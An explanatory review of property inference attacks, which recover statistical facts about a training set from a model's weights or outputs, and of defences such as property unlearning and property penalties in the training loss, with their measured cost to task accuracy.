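# Training objectives that suppress a dataset property in model parameters, and their cost to task performance

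## What is a dataset property, and how can it be read from a trained model?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights on a set of example records until the function does some task well, such as predicting a diagnosis or recognising speech. The trained weights therefore carry traces of the records, including traces of some dataset properties. A *dataset property* is a statistical fact about an entire training set, such as the proportion of records from women. Recovering such a fact from the trained model, without seeing the data, is called *property inference* or, in many papers, *distribution inference*. Suppressing a property means training or altering the model so that nobody can recover it. This may reduce *task performance*, which is how well the model does what its owner trained it for.

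Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, give a medical example. Two hospitals pool their records to train a model that predicts whether a patient will have to stay in hospital. Cryptography hides each hospital's records from the other, and both can only query the finished model. One hospital wants to know whether the other treats more women or more men. In an experiment on real patient data, each side contributed 2,000 records, and the second hospital's patients were split 33:67 between the sexes in some trials and 67:33 in others. The first hospital identified the right split 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Deleting the gender column before training lowered this only to 69%. Gender had almost no correlation with the length of stay, but it correlated with 15 of the other 139 features.

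### Properties, attributes and bodies of knowledge

The share of women among the patients describes the whole training set, whereas a particular patient's sex is an *attribute*, a feature of a single example. A network trained to find fractures in X-rays may also encode each patient's sex in its intermediate computations. Removing that information is a different problem from hiding the hospital's patient mix. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) notes that "attribute inference" usually means guessing a missing value in one person's record, but that some papers have also used the term for dataset properties.

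Developers of language models often want to suppress a body of knowledge, such as everything a model can recite from a series of novels, rather than a ratio or a column in a table. They specify this knowledge with a *forget set*, the data whose influence they want to remove. The *retain set* is the data on which the model's performance must not drop. *Unlearning* means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the forget set.

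### Shadow models and meta-classifiers

Property inference began with Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013), in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*. Their idea was to train one classifier to inspect others, and most later attacks keep that plan. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, set it out for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

1. The attacker picks two candidate properties, say "70% of the people in the training photographs are men" and "men and women appear equally often".
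2. For each candidate the attacker assembles an auxiliary dataset that has the property, using data that resemble the target's training data.
3. On each auxiliary dataset the attacker trains many *shadow models*. They share the target's architecture and training procedure, and differ from one another because each starts from its own random weights.
4. The attacker trains a *meta-classifier*, which takes a model as its input and predicts which property that model's training data had. The shadow models serve as its labelled examples. The attacker then applies it to the target.

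The meta-classifier's input depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with *white-box access* has the model's weights and can feed them in directly, while one with *black-box access* can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The curious hospital had black-box access. Zhang and colleagues had it send the model 1,000 patient records and join the resulting probabilities into one vector, because a single prediction carries too little information about a whole dataset. About 100 shadow models were enough to train the meta-classifier.

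Ateniese and colleagues worked with white-box access. In one experiment, they tested whether a speech recogniser had been trained only on recordings of Indian English speakers. They turned each recogniser into rows of numbers, one row per phoneme, and trained a decision tree on the rows. When the tree labelled a row "Indian", it was right 75% of the time. Keeping only the five phonemes that differed most between accents raised this to 95%. This was an easy test, though, because the training sets were so lopsided that, as they concede, nobody would be likely to sell classifiers trained on them.

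### Why the order of neurons must not matter

Reading weights is harder in a neural network because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Every neuron in a fully connected layer receives the same inputs and sends its output to the same neurons, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Training starts from random values, so the role each neuron ends up with is a matter of chance. A layer of 32 neurons has 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) equivalent orderings, and a meta-classifier that takes the weights as one long list has to recognise the same pattern in any of them.

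Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried a plain white-box attack. In the settings where the property was tied to the label, the attack reached 80% to 97% accuracy on logistic regression, which has no hidden neurons to reorder. On small neural networks in the same settings, its accuracy was only 49% to 65%, while the black-box attack reached 74% to 98%. An attacker who reads the weights naively can therefore do worse than one with only black-box access, even though white-box access is nominally stronger.

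Ganju (2018), in *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, compared three remedies: sorting the neurons into a standard order, treating the network as a graph, and treating each layer as a set. Sets worked best. If **w**ᵢⱼ stands for the weights and bias of neuron *j* in layer *i*, the meta-classifier computes

Lᵢ = Σⱼ φᵢ(**w**ᵢⱼ),  guess = ρ(L₁, …, Lₖ),

where the φᵢ and ρ are small neural networks that the attacker trains on the shadow models. (In the full design φᵢ also receives the previous layer's features, since the neurons there may have changed places as well.) A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the guess does not depend on the order of the neurons. With this method Ganju and colleagues found that a smile detector leaked the relative attractiveness of the people in its training photographs. A detector of Bitcoin mining likewise revealed whether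 its training logs came from machines with patches against the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws. Suri and Evans later extended the method to convolutional networks, where positions inside a filter do matter and only the filters may change places.

### The distinguishing game

Suri and Evans also gave the attack a formal definition, as a game between a trainer and an adversary. Both know a distribution 𝒟 of records and two transformations of it, 𝒢₀ and 𝒢₁; the first might set the share of women at 50%, the second at 70%. The trainer tosses a fair coin *b* ∈ {0, 1}, draws a training set from 𝒢_b(𝒟), trains a model *M* on it and hands over *M*. The adversary applies an algorithm ℋ to *M* and announces a guess *b̂*. The adversary's advantage is

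Adv = | Pr[*b̂* | *b*] − Pr[*b̂* | ¬*b*] |,

the gap between how often the adversary makes a given guess when it is true and how often when it is false. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and perfect inference an advantage of 1. With a fair coin the advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the hospital's 73% corresponds to 0.46.

Many attackers would rather estimate the share than choose between two values, and *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) extends the game to cover them. The trainer draws an index *r* from any set of possible distributions, and the advantage becomes the expected reduction in the adversary's error compared with the best guess made without the model. For a share between 0 and 1, that guess is one half, with an average error of one quarter.

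Accuracy alone is a poor measure of an attack, because a dataset with 20% women is easier to tell from one with 90% than from one with 30%. Suri and Evans therefore convert each result into the number of records an attacker would have to draw from the training distribution to do equally well. A random sample of *n* records estimates a share α with a mean squared error of α(1 − α)/*n*, so an attack with squared error ω is equivalent to *n* = α(1 − α)/ω records.

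Attack results vary widely by dataset and property. A meta-classifier examined the weights of a model that estimated age from hand X-rays and had no input field for sex. It recovered the share of female patients with a mean squared error of 0.001, or a typical error of roughly three percentage points, which is about as informative as seeing 270 records. For a model that predicted income from census data, the same kind of attack on the share of women was only as informative as about nine records. On race, its squared error was 0.091, slightly better than the 0.1 from guessing one half every time. In the two-way game, most attacks outside the X-ray and graph datasets were less informative than seeing one record.

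An attack's measured accuracy also depends on how well the experiment is controlled. In one well-known test, the attacker must infer whether 38% or 65% of the people in a census training set are women. Suri and Evans reproduced an accuracy of 97% under the conditions Ganju and colleagues had used, where attacker and victim drew on overlapping data and changing the ratio of women could also change the dataset's size or label balance. Accuracy fell to 62% once they separated the data and held size and label balance fixed, so much of the original success had come from other differences between the datasets. A suppression method that defeats a badly controlled attack may therefore have removed something other than the property.

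### Why a property enters the weights

The overall share of women in a dataset can affect the parameters of a model trained to predict hospital stays, even though the model doesn't need that share to make its predictions. Hartmann and colleagues identify three sources of such effects. Their analysis centers on 𝔼[Y|X], the expected label Y given features X, which predictive models are trained to estimate.

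A dataset property can be read most directly from a trained model when it changes 𝔼[Y|X], the expected label given the features. For example, a shop might train a model to predict who will buy a surfboard, with the month as one feature. June raises the prediction if the customers live in the northern hemisphere and lowers it if they live in the southern. A competitor can infer the hemisphere from the model because the correct predictions differ between the two.

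A property that does not change the correct answers can also affect a model's parameters if the model has the wrong form. Hartmann and colleagues use data that follow Y = X + 1 plus noise and fit a line through the origin, Y = βX, which cannot represent the constant. As the amount of data grows, the fitted slope converges to 1 + 𝔼[X]/𝔼[X²]. For example, if X has mean 1 and mean square 2, the slope is 1.5. Doubling every X raises the mean to 2 and the mean square to 8, so the slope falls to 1.25. The relationship between X and Y has not changed, but the size of the X values can be read from the slope, however much data is used.

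The remaining source is chance, which more data does remove. When a correctly specified line is fitted to *n* records, its slope varies around the true value with variance σ²/(*n*s²), where σ² is the variance of the noise and s² is the variance of the feature. If the feature's standard deviation is twice as large in one candidate dataset as in the other, the slopes fitted to that dataset have a quarter of the variance. A slope far from the true value is therefore more likely to have come from the dataset with the narrower feature. Both slope variances approach zero as *n* grows.

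Hartmann and colleagues tested all three on small neural networks with synthetic data, attacking 1,024 target models in each experiment. When the property changed 𝔼[Y|X], models that fitted the data better leaked more. In other experiments the property was the average value of the features, which did not affect 𝔼[Y|X]. When the attacker had to estimate that average, models that fitted worse leaked more, and larger training sets reduced leakage. Better modelling therefore reduces leakage and improves task performance when the leakage comes from poor fit or scarce data, but hiding a property that alters the correct answers makes predictions worse, because a perfect model leaks such a property the most.

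In real datasets, the sources of leakage are mixed. Zhang and colleagues added an artificial attribute to their data so they could control its correlations, and found that attacks on neural networks stayed near chance when the attribute had no link to the label. The hospital attack still reached 73% accuracy on real gender data, where the correlation was close to zero but not exactly zero.

### Why differential privacy does little here

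*Differential privacy* is the usual formal protection for training data. A training procedure satisfies it if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number the developer chooses. An attacker then learns almost nothing about whether a given person's record was present. This guarantee does not cover the share of women in the dataset, because no single record determines it.

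The differential privacy guarantee extends to groups, but for *k* records the factor grows to e^(kε). Changing a dataset of 2,000 patients from 33% women to 67% means replacing 680 men's records with women's. Each replacement is one removal and one addition, so *k* is 1,360, and with ε = 1 the bound becomes e¹³⁶⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. Zhang and colleagues note that making ε small enough for a meaningful bound would greatly reduce the model's usefulness. A good differentially private algorithm is designed to preserve accurate population statistics.

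Ateniese and colleagues tested this by clustering network traffic from 70 training sets, using an algorithm that added differentially private noise at every access to the data. The positions of the cluster centres still differed visibly depending on whether the data included traffic to Google. This result is consistent with the argument above but weaker, because they show it in plots and give no error rate.

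### Whom does the leak harm?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, doubts that property inference deserves much concern, because it reveals a general fact about a dataset and hardly ever anything about an identifiable person. A company may be embarrassed if an attack reveals that it trained a classifier on Google traffic, or an image generator mainly on pictures of white men, but this exposes nobody in the data. Defences also reduce accuracy, and European rules that treat releasing a model like releasing its data may push developers into adopting protection they do not need.

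This seems right as a claim about individuals in large datasets, and the low leakage that Suri and Evans measured on most of their datasets supports it. But it ignores the data's owner. Ateniese and colleagues said from the start that they were not interested in personal privacy. They worried that a vendor whose speech recogniser outperforms its rivals because of a well-chosen mix of speakers would reveal that mix with every copy sold. A retailer that trains a shared recommendation model may also reveal which of its products sell best. Knowing which machines lack a security patch would help someone plan an intrusion.

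The claim about individuals is also weaker for smaller datasets. In *federated learning*, many devices train a shared model on data that stay on each device, and one of these devices may be a phone with its owner's health measurements. A property of that dataset is a fact about the owner, and Domingo-Ferrer grants this exception. Hartmann and colleagues describe a related case, a cancer database to which patients contribute repeated measurements of weight and blood pressure. An attacker who can roughly estimate one person's values, but knows no exact record, could test whether that person's data were used to train the model, and so whether the person has cancer.

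### Adding a penalty to the loss

Training normally minimises a *task loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The methods of suppression that concern a loss function add a second term:

minimise over θ:  L_task(θ) + λ · P(θ).

θ stands for the model's weights. P is the *property penalty*, which grows with how well some reader can recover the unwanted information, and λ is the *suppression weight*, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task loss. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. As λ rises, the optimiser puts more weight on making the information harder to recover, even if prediction errors grow.

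The penalty can measure the property from the model's weights, outputs, or activations. A penalty on the weights can use a meta-classifier like Ganju's and penalize the model whenever the meta-classifier is confident. A penalty on the outputs uses only the model's predictions on a chosen list of inputs, which are all that a black-box attacker has. *Activations* are the values that the neurons take while the network processes one input, and a penalty on them usually uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute or concept from the activations. The choice among these three limits the protection. Two networks with different weights can produce identical outputs, so a penalty that alters only the weights may do nothing against an attacker who sends queries.

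How to read information from a model depends on what one wants to suppress. An attribute varies across examples, so a single model supplies all the data needed to train a probe. A forget set needs no separate probe, because the model's own loss on that set can serve as the measurement, and unlearning losses for language models use this. A dataset property is harder to read because each model has only one training set, and hence one value of the property. The defender, like the attacker, must therefore train shadow models to learn how the property shows up in a trained model.

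Some training objectives can reduce leakage without targeting a particular property. Hartmann and colleagues tested *invariant risk minimisation*, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same across several sources of data. They measured how well an attacker could tell whether one of four parties had contributed to the training set. Attacks on the invariant models were much less accurate than attacks on ordinary models, but still better than chance. The invariant models predicted less accurately than ordinary ones on data like their training data, but more accurately when a spurious correlation was reversed.

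P(θ) measures only what one particular reader can recover, so a low value may mean that the information is gone or that this reader can no longer detect it. *Residual information* is what a freshly trained meta-classifier, a new probe or a round of fine-tuning can still extract. This question arose for Stock and colleagues with the simplest version of the method, which they call property unlearning. It adjusts a trained network's weights until a meta-classifier can no longer identify which property the training data had.

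## Can a finished network be edited so that its weights no longer show the property?

Property unlearning starts from a network that its owner has finished training and is about to publish, sell or share with partners. Stock and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every weight, knows settings such as the batch size and the number of passes over the data, and has either part of the training data or a fair idea of its distribution. The owner wants to adjust the weights until this attacker cannot tell whether the training data had property A or property B, while the network still predicts about as well as before.

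### Rescaling the neurons

Some edits leave a network's predictions exactly as they were. Ganju and colleagues proposed one in 2018 for networks that use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights **w** and bias *b*, and the next layer multiplies its output by *v*. For any positive constant *c*,

(*v*/*c*) · ReLU(*c***w**·**x** + *cb*) = *v* · ReLU(**w**·**x** + *b*).

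The owner can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by *c* and divide its outgoing weights by *c* without changing what the network computes. If the owner uses a different constant for each neuron, the weights may look quite different from those of the shadow models on which the attacker trained the meta-classifier.

Stock and colleagues object that this works only for ReLU and a close variant, leaky ReLU, so an owner who uses another activation function would have to change the architecture. It also seems easy to undo. An attacker can go through the layers in order, dividing each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. This cancels the owner's constants, and the attacker can put the shadow models into the same standard form before training the meta-classifier. Ganju had already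 tried an attack that sorted and normalised the weights. An edit that is harder to reverse probably has to change the network's predictions at least slightly, as property unlearning does.

### The algorithm

The owner first builds an attack on their own network. This is easier for the owner than for an outsider because the owner can take the auxiliary datasets directly from the training set, whereas an outsider has to find or imitate suitable data. Stock and colleagues expect an owner to reach more than 99% accuracy this way. They use a set-based meta-classifier, the kind Ganju found most effective, and keep its weights fixed afterwards.

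Given the target's weights θ, the meta-classifier outputs *k* probabilities *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₖ, one for each candidate property. If it had no idea which was true, each would be 1/*k*. Its usefulness to an attacker is the largest deviation from that value:

*u*(*Y*) = maxᵢ | *Y*ᵢ − 1/*k* |.

The edit then runs in a loop:

1. Compute *Y* and *u* for the current weights.
2. Compute the gradients that would move every *Y*ᵢ towards 1/*k*, and change the target's weights by a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step.
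3. Compute *u* again. If it has fallen, keep the new weights. If not, go back to the old ones and halve the learning rate.
4. Stop when no *Y*ᵢ differs noticeably from 1/*k*.

The gradients in step 2 come from backpropagation. When a neural network is trained in the ordinary way, backpropagation computes how each weight affects the prediction error. Here it computes how each of the target's weights affects the meta-classifier's output, which is possible because the meta-classifier is itself a neural network that takes those weights as input.

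Stock and colleagues give an example output of [0.923, 0.077], meaning the meta-classifier is 92.3% confident that the training data had property A. With two candidates the goal is [0.5, 0.5], so *u* is 0.423. If one step changes the output to [0.70, 0.30], *u* falls to 0.20 and the owner keeps the new weights. If the step is too long and changes the output to [0.04, 0.96], the meta-classifier favours B more strongly than it had favoured A, and *u* rises to 0.46. The owner then restores the old weights and tries again at half the learning rate. The owner would keep the weights after a milder overshoot, to [0.20, 0.80], because *u* would still fall, to 0.30, and the next step would move the output back towards A. In the run they plot, eight rounds bring *u* close to zero.

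Property unlearning does not measure task performance at any point. In the earlier notation for penalised training, it minimises P(θ) alone, without L_task, so it has no suppression weight to set. It protects the network's accuracy only indirectly, by starting from trained weights, shortening steps that overshoot and stopping once the meta-classifier's output no longer favours any value of the property.

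### Results against the same meta-classifier

Stock and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), census records and photographs of faces (UTKFace). For each dataset they trained 2,000 shadow models to train the meta-classifier and 2,000 target models to edit. All the networks were small. The digit networks had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, the census networks had a hidden layer of 20, and the face networks had three convolutional blocks. The table gives the meta-classifier's accuracy before the edit, and the target models' accuracy on their own task before and after it.

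| Dataset and task | Property A | Property B | Meta-classifier before | Task accuracy, A models | Task accuracy, B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: recognise digits | clean images | images with added noise | 100% | 94.6% → 94.2% | 88.3% → 87.5% |
| Census: predict income | men and women 1:1 | men and women 2:1 | 99.3% | 84.8% → 84.7% | 84.6% → 84.3% |
| UTKFace: recognise gender | only White faces | no White faces | 99.8% | 88.2% → 86.9% | 87.9% → 87.8% |

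After the edit, the meta-classifier could not infer the property of any MNIST target, and its outputs on the other two datasets also moved to around 0.5. Task accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points on MNIST, 0.2 on Census and 0.8 on UTKFace, where nearly all of the loss occurred in the models trained on White faces. An early version of the paper, *Property Unlearning* (2022), therefore called the method "both efficient and reliable".

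It is less clear what the edit removed. Stock and colleagues used census datasets of equal size but describe no attempt to keep the share of high earners the same in both. Some of their meta-classifier's 99.3% accuracy may therefore have come from differences in income rather than in the sex ratio. The poorly controlled census attack described earlier has the same weakness.

After the edit, the two groups' accuracies on MNIST were 94.2% and 87.5%. If both groups were tested on the same images, an attacker with some labelled digits could probably tell them apart by counting mistakes, without needing the weights.

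### Fifteen rounds against different meta-classifiers

The loss in accuracy may be small because the edit only fools this one meta-classifier, which could also explain the flat output of [0.5, 0.5]. Image classifiers often fail on *adversarial examples*, pictures that someone has altered slightly, using the classifier's gradients, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The changes are too small for a person to notice. Property unlearning applies much the same procedure to the meta-classifier, but changes the target's weights instead of pixels.

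Stock and colleagues tested this with meta-classifiers that had played no part in the edit. They applied property unlearning to each of 200 MNIST target models 15 times, using a different meta-classifier each time, in random order. They then checked whether five other meta-classifiers, trained on separate shadow models, could still detect the property. They ran the experiment four times with different testers, so that each of the 20 meta-classifiers was a tester once.

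A single round had little effect on the testers, which were still correct for most targets. With further rounds, their average output moved towards 0.5, and it was close to that for both properties after about ten rounds.

That average is misleading. An output of 0 means certainty that the property is A, and 1 means certainty that it is B. A meta-classifier that outputs 0.02 for half the models and 0.98 for the other half therefore averages 0.5, even though none of its outputs is close to 0.5. After 15 rounds, the testers' outputs covered the whole range from 0 to 1, and most testers had a median well away from 0.5. Some still classified most or all of the 200 targets correctly with high confidence. The edits had gone too far for other testers, which predicted the opposite property with high confidence.

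A meta-classifier's wrong answers don't necessarily protect the model's owner. In the distinguishing game, the adversary's advantage is an absolute value, so a meta-classifier that is always wrong scores as high as one that is always right. An attacker could detect the reversal by applying property unlearning to a few shadow models, whose properties are known, and could then flip the answers. This works only if the meta-classifier swaps A and B, because one that always answers B reveals nothing. The published plots for individual testers cover only targets with property A, so they don't show which happened.

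The meta-classifiers that still gave the right answer are the bigger problem, because the owner cannot choose which meta-classifier an attacker will use. More rounds might eventually defeat the strongest ones, but would push the weaker ones further past the midpoint. The published version of the paper, from 2023, has a new title and a different conclusion, which is that property unlearning works against a specific attacker but does not generalise to others of the same class.

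The lead author, Stock (2025), repeats this conclusion in a doctoral dissertation, *Challenges and Solutions for the Protection of Training Data*. Property unlearning fails one of the dissertation's three requirements for a defence, because it does not make every attacker under the same threat model much less successful. The other two requirements are that a defence needs no change to the data or the architecture and that it reduces task performance only slightly.

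Even this test favoured the defence somewhat, because all the testers had been trained on unedited shadow models. An attacker who knows the owner's method can apply it to the shadow models and train a new meta-classifier to recognise the property after the edit. Stock proposes this experiment as future work. Until someone runs it, an edited network could retain considerably more information about the property than the five testers detected.

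### Where in the weights is the property?

Stock and colleagues suspected that different meta-classifiers relied on different parts of the same network. They examined this with LIME, a tool that explains a classifier's decision by altering the input many times and recording which alterations change the output. The input was all 101,770 weights and biases of one MNIST target. They ran LIME on two meta-classifiers trained in the same way on the same shadow models, and drew heat maps of each weight's importance. Of the 784 weights they show, some were similarly important for both meta-classifiers, but many differed greatly in importance between the two.

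Stock later judged that this comparison had not fully accounted for the arbitrary order of neurons within a layer, and redid it. The new version compares only the overall distribution of importance values across the first layer. It also adds a second tool, *integrated gradients*, which uses the meta-classifier's internal gradients instead of trial alterations. With importance rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the means for the two meta-classifiers were 0.613 and 0.400 with integrated gradients, and 0.537 and 0.488 with LIME. Stock concludes that two meta-classifiers with the same goal seem to rely on different parts of a network.

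The repeat adds little support for this. A distribution does not record which weight had which importance, so two meta-classifiers could depend on the same weights and still produce different distributions. The gap between 0.613 and 0.400 is also mostly a product of the rescaling. Before rescaling, both means are very close to zero. Zero then lands at a different point on the new scale for each meta-classifier, because their most extreme values lie at different distances above and below it. Both comparisons also look at only one target and one pair of meta-classifiers. The 15-round experiment is better evidence that the property leaves more than one readable trace, since some testers could still read it after the owner had edited the network against 15 others.

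A further experiment used no meta-classifier. Stock and colleagues used *t-SNE*, which draws high-dimensional data on a flat map so that similar items lie close together, without using labels. They gave it the weights of 2,000 shadow models per dataset, half with each property. On the MNIST and UTKFace maps, models with property A gathered near the centre and most models with property B lay further out. Guessing the property from a model's distance to the centre alone would be right 86.7% of the time on MNIST and 72.0% on UTKFace, against 50% for random guessing. An attacker would still need a large collection of comparable models to draw the map, and would need to know which property belongs in the middle.

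On the Census data, t-SNE showed no such grouping. The paper suggests that tabular data may behave differently or that the property may have a weaker effect on the weights, but does not settle on a reason. The second explanation is plausible, because noise on every image or the absence of White faces affects the whole training set, whereas changing the ratio of men to women from 1:1 to 2:1 leaves most records unchanged. This ratio is also the most realistic of the three properties. The trained meta-classifier still identified it almost perfectly, so a lack of visible clusters does not show that a model is safe. The t-SNE maps cover only unedited models. Repeating them after property unlearning would have been an easy way to check whether the edit changes the broad pattern or only the details that one meta-classifier uses.

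### Does full removal have to damage the model?

Stock and colleagues conjecture from these results that properties of the training data are present throughout the weights, and that removing one completely from a trained network is therefore "hard to impossible, without severely harming its utility".

The first half of this conjecture fits the evidence reasonably well, at least for small networks and strong properties. The second half is about lost task accuracy, which the experiments barely measure. The conference paper reports that one round of property unlearning lowered task accuracy by less than one point on average, but it doesn't report accuracy after fifteen rounds. A test of the conjecture would edit networks more and more heavily, measuring each network's task accuracy and how well newly trained meta-classifiers could still detect the property. The conjecture would be supported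 if accuracy collapsed before those meta-classifiers failed.

The census figures suggest that good income prediction doesn't require the original sex ratio to be in the weights. Before any editing, models trained on equal numbers of men and women reached 84.8% accuracy, and models trained on two men per woman reached 84.6%. An owner with 2:1 data could discard some of the men's records, retrain on a 1:1 sample and get a network that is about as accurate and whose weights reflect the 1:1 ratio. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes such resampling as effective but less practical for existing models, since their owners would have to repeat the training. Resampling also doesn't help with every property, because someone who has only noisy digits cannot resample them into clean ones.

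The conjecture is therefore more plausible as a claim about editing a finished network. Weights that perform well and hide the ratio exist, but editing may not reach them by taking small steps from the original network, guided by one meta-classifier at a time.

The reported experiments tested the method only against meta-classifiers that choose between two options. The rule of pushing each output towards 1/*k* extends to any number of options, *k*, and *Property Unlearning* reports signs that the method can also hide several properties at once. However, *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025) adapts the same type of meta-classifier to distinguish up to 20 classes, which lets an attacker estimate a proportion and not just which group is larger. An edit that leaves a two-way meta-classifier unable to tell 1:1 from 2:1 gives no assurance against one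 trained on 20 different ratios.

Network size is another limit. Suri and Evans have inferred properties from the weights of convolutional networks with up to eight layers, but *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) notes that the computation and memory needed are very hard to provide for complex models, and uses a black-box attack instead. Large models are therefore harder to attack through their weights, but also harder to defend by property unlearning, because the owner has to build a working attack before editing the network.

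### Defences since 2023

Recent papers offer little sign of a better way to edit a trained classifier. *QuanText* (2026), which protects text datasets before their owners share them, still names property unlearning and adversarial training as the techniques available for classifiers. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* likewise calls the existing defences limited. Many firms rely on secrecy, which isn't an option for an owner who plans to publish the weights. *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025) observes that worries about intellectual property have made firms more cautious with architectures and parameters, and that this restricts white-box attacks.

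Stock suggests *knowledge distillation* as another candidate. The owner trains a second, smaller network to reproduce the first one's output probabilities and releases only the second, which has less capacity to store incidental facts about the data. Other researchers have found that distillation can help against adversarial examples and attacks that test whether a given record was in the training set, but it did not noticeably reduce attacks that reconstruct inputs or copy a model. Its effect on property inference is unknown. It may not help, because the small network learns to imitate the large one's outputs, and a black-box attacker can infer properties from outputs alone.

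Stock and colleagues recommended that further work focus on training instead of finished networks. They proposed adding a property penalty to the training loss, so that the property is hidden while the network is still learning its task. The idea comes from fair representation learning, where similar terms discourage a network from encoding biased information. They expected the penalty to reduce task performance only slightly, since the network would adapt to both demands together, but they did not test this. If the penalty depends on one fixed meta-classifier, training might produce weights that defeat only that classifier, as property unlearning did. Stock later suggested retraining the meta-classifier throughout the process, so that it keeps adjusting to how the network hides the property.

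## Does it work better to put the penalty in the training loss?

Two methods from 2024 penalise a dataset property while the network is still learning its task. One trains the network to mislead a fixed meta-classifier that reads its outputs, and the other trains it against a meta-classifier that keeps learning. Both reduced accuracy only slightly in most published tests, but neither is designed to hide the property from an attacker who has the weights.

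The idea is older than either method. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr used it in 2018 against *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Their method, adversarial regularisation, trains two networks alternately. An attack network learns to tell training records from other records by the classifier's output probabilities, while the classifier learns to predict labels and to make the attack network fail. Noorbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues tested the method in *Inf2Guard* (2024) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier was 75% accurate, and an attacker guessed membership correctly 53% of the time, against 50% for chance. Their own unprotected network was 78.9% accurate, but the attacker guessed correctly 70.1% of the time.

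A single training run gives this attack network thousands of labelled examples, one for each record, but only one value of a dataset property. The 2024 methods handle this differently, which affects what their results can show.

### Penalising the inferred ratio

In *Property Inference as a Regression Problem*, Stock, Lange and colleagues (2024) prepared the meta-classifier in advance and left it unchanged. They borrowed the form of the loss from Grari and colleagues (2020), who used it to make decision trees fairer.

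The owner builds the meta-classifier much as a black-box attacker would, from 1,800 shadow models, 200 for each of nine ratios from 0.1 to 0.9. The query inputs can come from somewhere else entirely. For models trained on the UTKFace photographs, they were 13,233 pictures from another face collection. The meta-classifier estimates the ratio as a number instead of choosing between two options, and the owner then trains the real model with the loss

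ℓ = (1 − λ) · mse(labels, predictions) + λ · mse(target ratio, inferred ratio),

where mse is the mean squared error and the target ratio is the value the owner wants an attacker to infer. In the experiments it was always 0.5. As in property unlearning, the gradients pass through the meta-classifier, but here they reach the model's weights by way of its outputs.

Suppose the suppression weight λ is 0.15, the task error is 0.10, and the meta-classifier infers a ratio of 0.8. The task term is 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085 and the penalty is 0.15 × (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.0135, so the total loss is 0.0985. If the model's parameters changed so that the meta-classifier inferred 0.5, the penalty would be zero, and the total loss would fall as long as the task error stayed below about 0.116. With λ at 0.01, the same change would lower the total loss only if the task error stayed below about 0.101. A larger λ therefore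 allows a larger increase in task error before hiding the ratio stops reducing the total loss.

The owner also has to choose the target. Stock suggests that in practice it might be wise to pick a value far from the true ratio, or a random one. A random target seems safer, because if owners were known to pick distant targets, an attacker who inferred 0.9 would have reason to suspect that the true ratio was low.

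### Effect on accuracy

Stock and colleagues tested the defence on UTKFace and CIFAR-10, training ten models for each of the nine ratios. The face models predicted gender, and the hidden ratio was the share of people aged 60 or over. The CIFAR-10 models recognised objects and animals, and the hidden ratio was the share of animal pictures. The scores below are R², which is 1 for perfect estimates of the hidden ratio and 0 for always giving the average ratio.

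| Dataset | R², λ = 0 | R², λ = 0.15 | Task accuracy, λ = 0 | Task accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.63 | 0.070 | 86.19% | 86.60% at λ = 0.15; 84.91% at λ = 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.069 | 67.46% | 67.33% at λ = 0.25 |

They also tried weights (λ) of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on both datasets, and 0.07 on CIFAR-10, but show the accuracies for these weights only in box plots. The inferred ratios moved closer to 0.5 as λ rose. They recommend λ = 0.15, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. Raising λ further helped very little on CIFAR-10, where R² was still 0.067 at λ = 0.25.

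On UTKFace, raising the penalty weight from 0.15 to 0.2 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Stock and colleagues mention two outliers at higher weights, so a few badly trained models may account for some of this drop. The slight rise at 0.15 is probably noise. Still, an owner can't assume that a weight just above the recommended one is harmless, and would have to find the limit for each dataset.

Two datasets are also limited evidence that suppression hardly reduces task performance. On CIFAR-10, the hidden ratio is the proportion of animal pictures, which depends directly on the labels because six of the ten classes are animals. A network trained on few animals may predict them too rarely, and training it to behave as if half its pictures were animals could correct that bias. The method could not be used on the third dataset, US census records, because the models there were random forests. Yet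 the ratio of men to women in those records is the kind of customer information a company might actually want to hide.

### Do other meta-classifiers still find the ratio?

Property unlearning failed against meta-classifiers that were not used in the edit. Stock and colleagues argue that a black-box defence should do better, because outputs contain much less information than weights and so give an attacker fewer other ways to infer the property. They reported that protecting a model against one meta-classifier limited another "at the same rate".

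Stock's dissertation, published a year later, leaves that wording out of its version of the paper, and its detailed figures do not support it. Stock trained five more meta-classifiers for each dataset, using separate shadow models, and applied them to models defended with λ = 0.15. Their average R² fell from 0.58 to 0.30 on UTKFace and from 0.64 to 0.32 on CIFAR-10. The R² of the meta-classifier used in training had fallen to 0.07.

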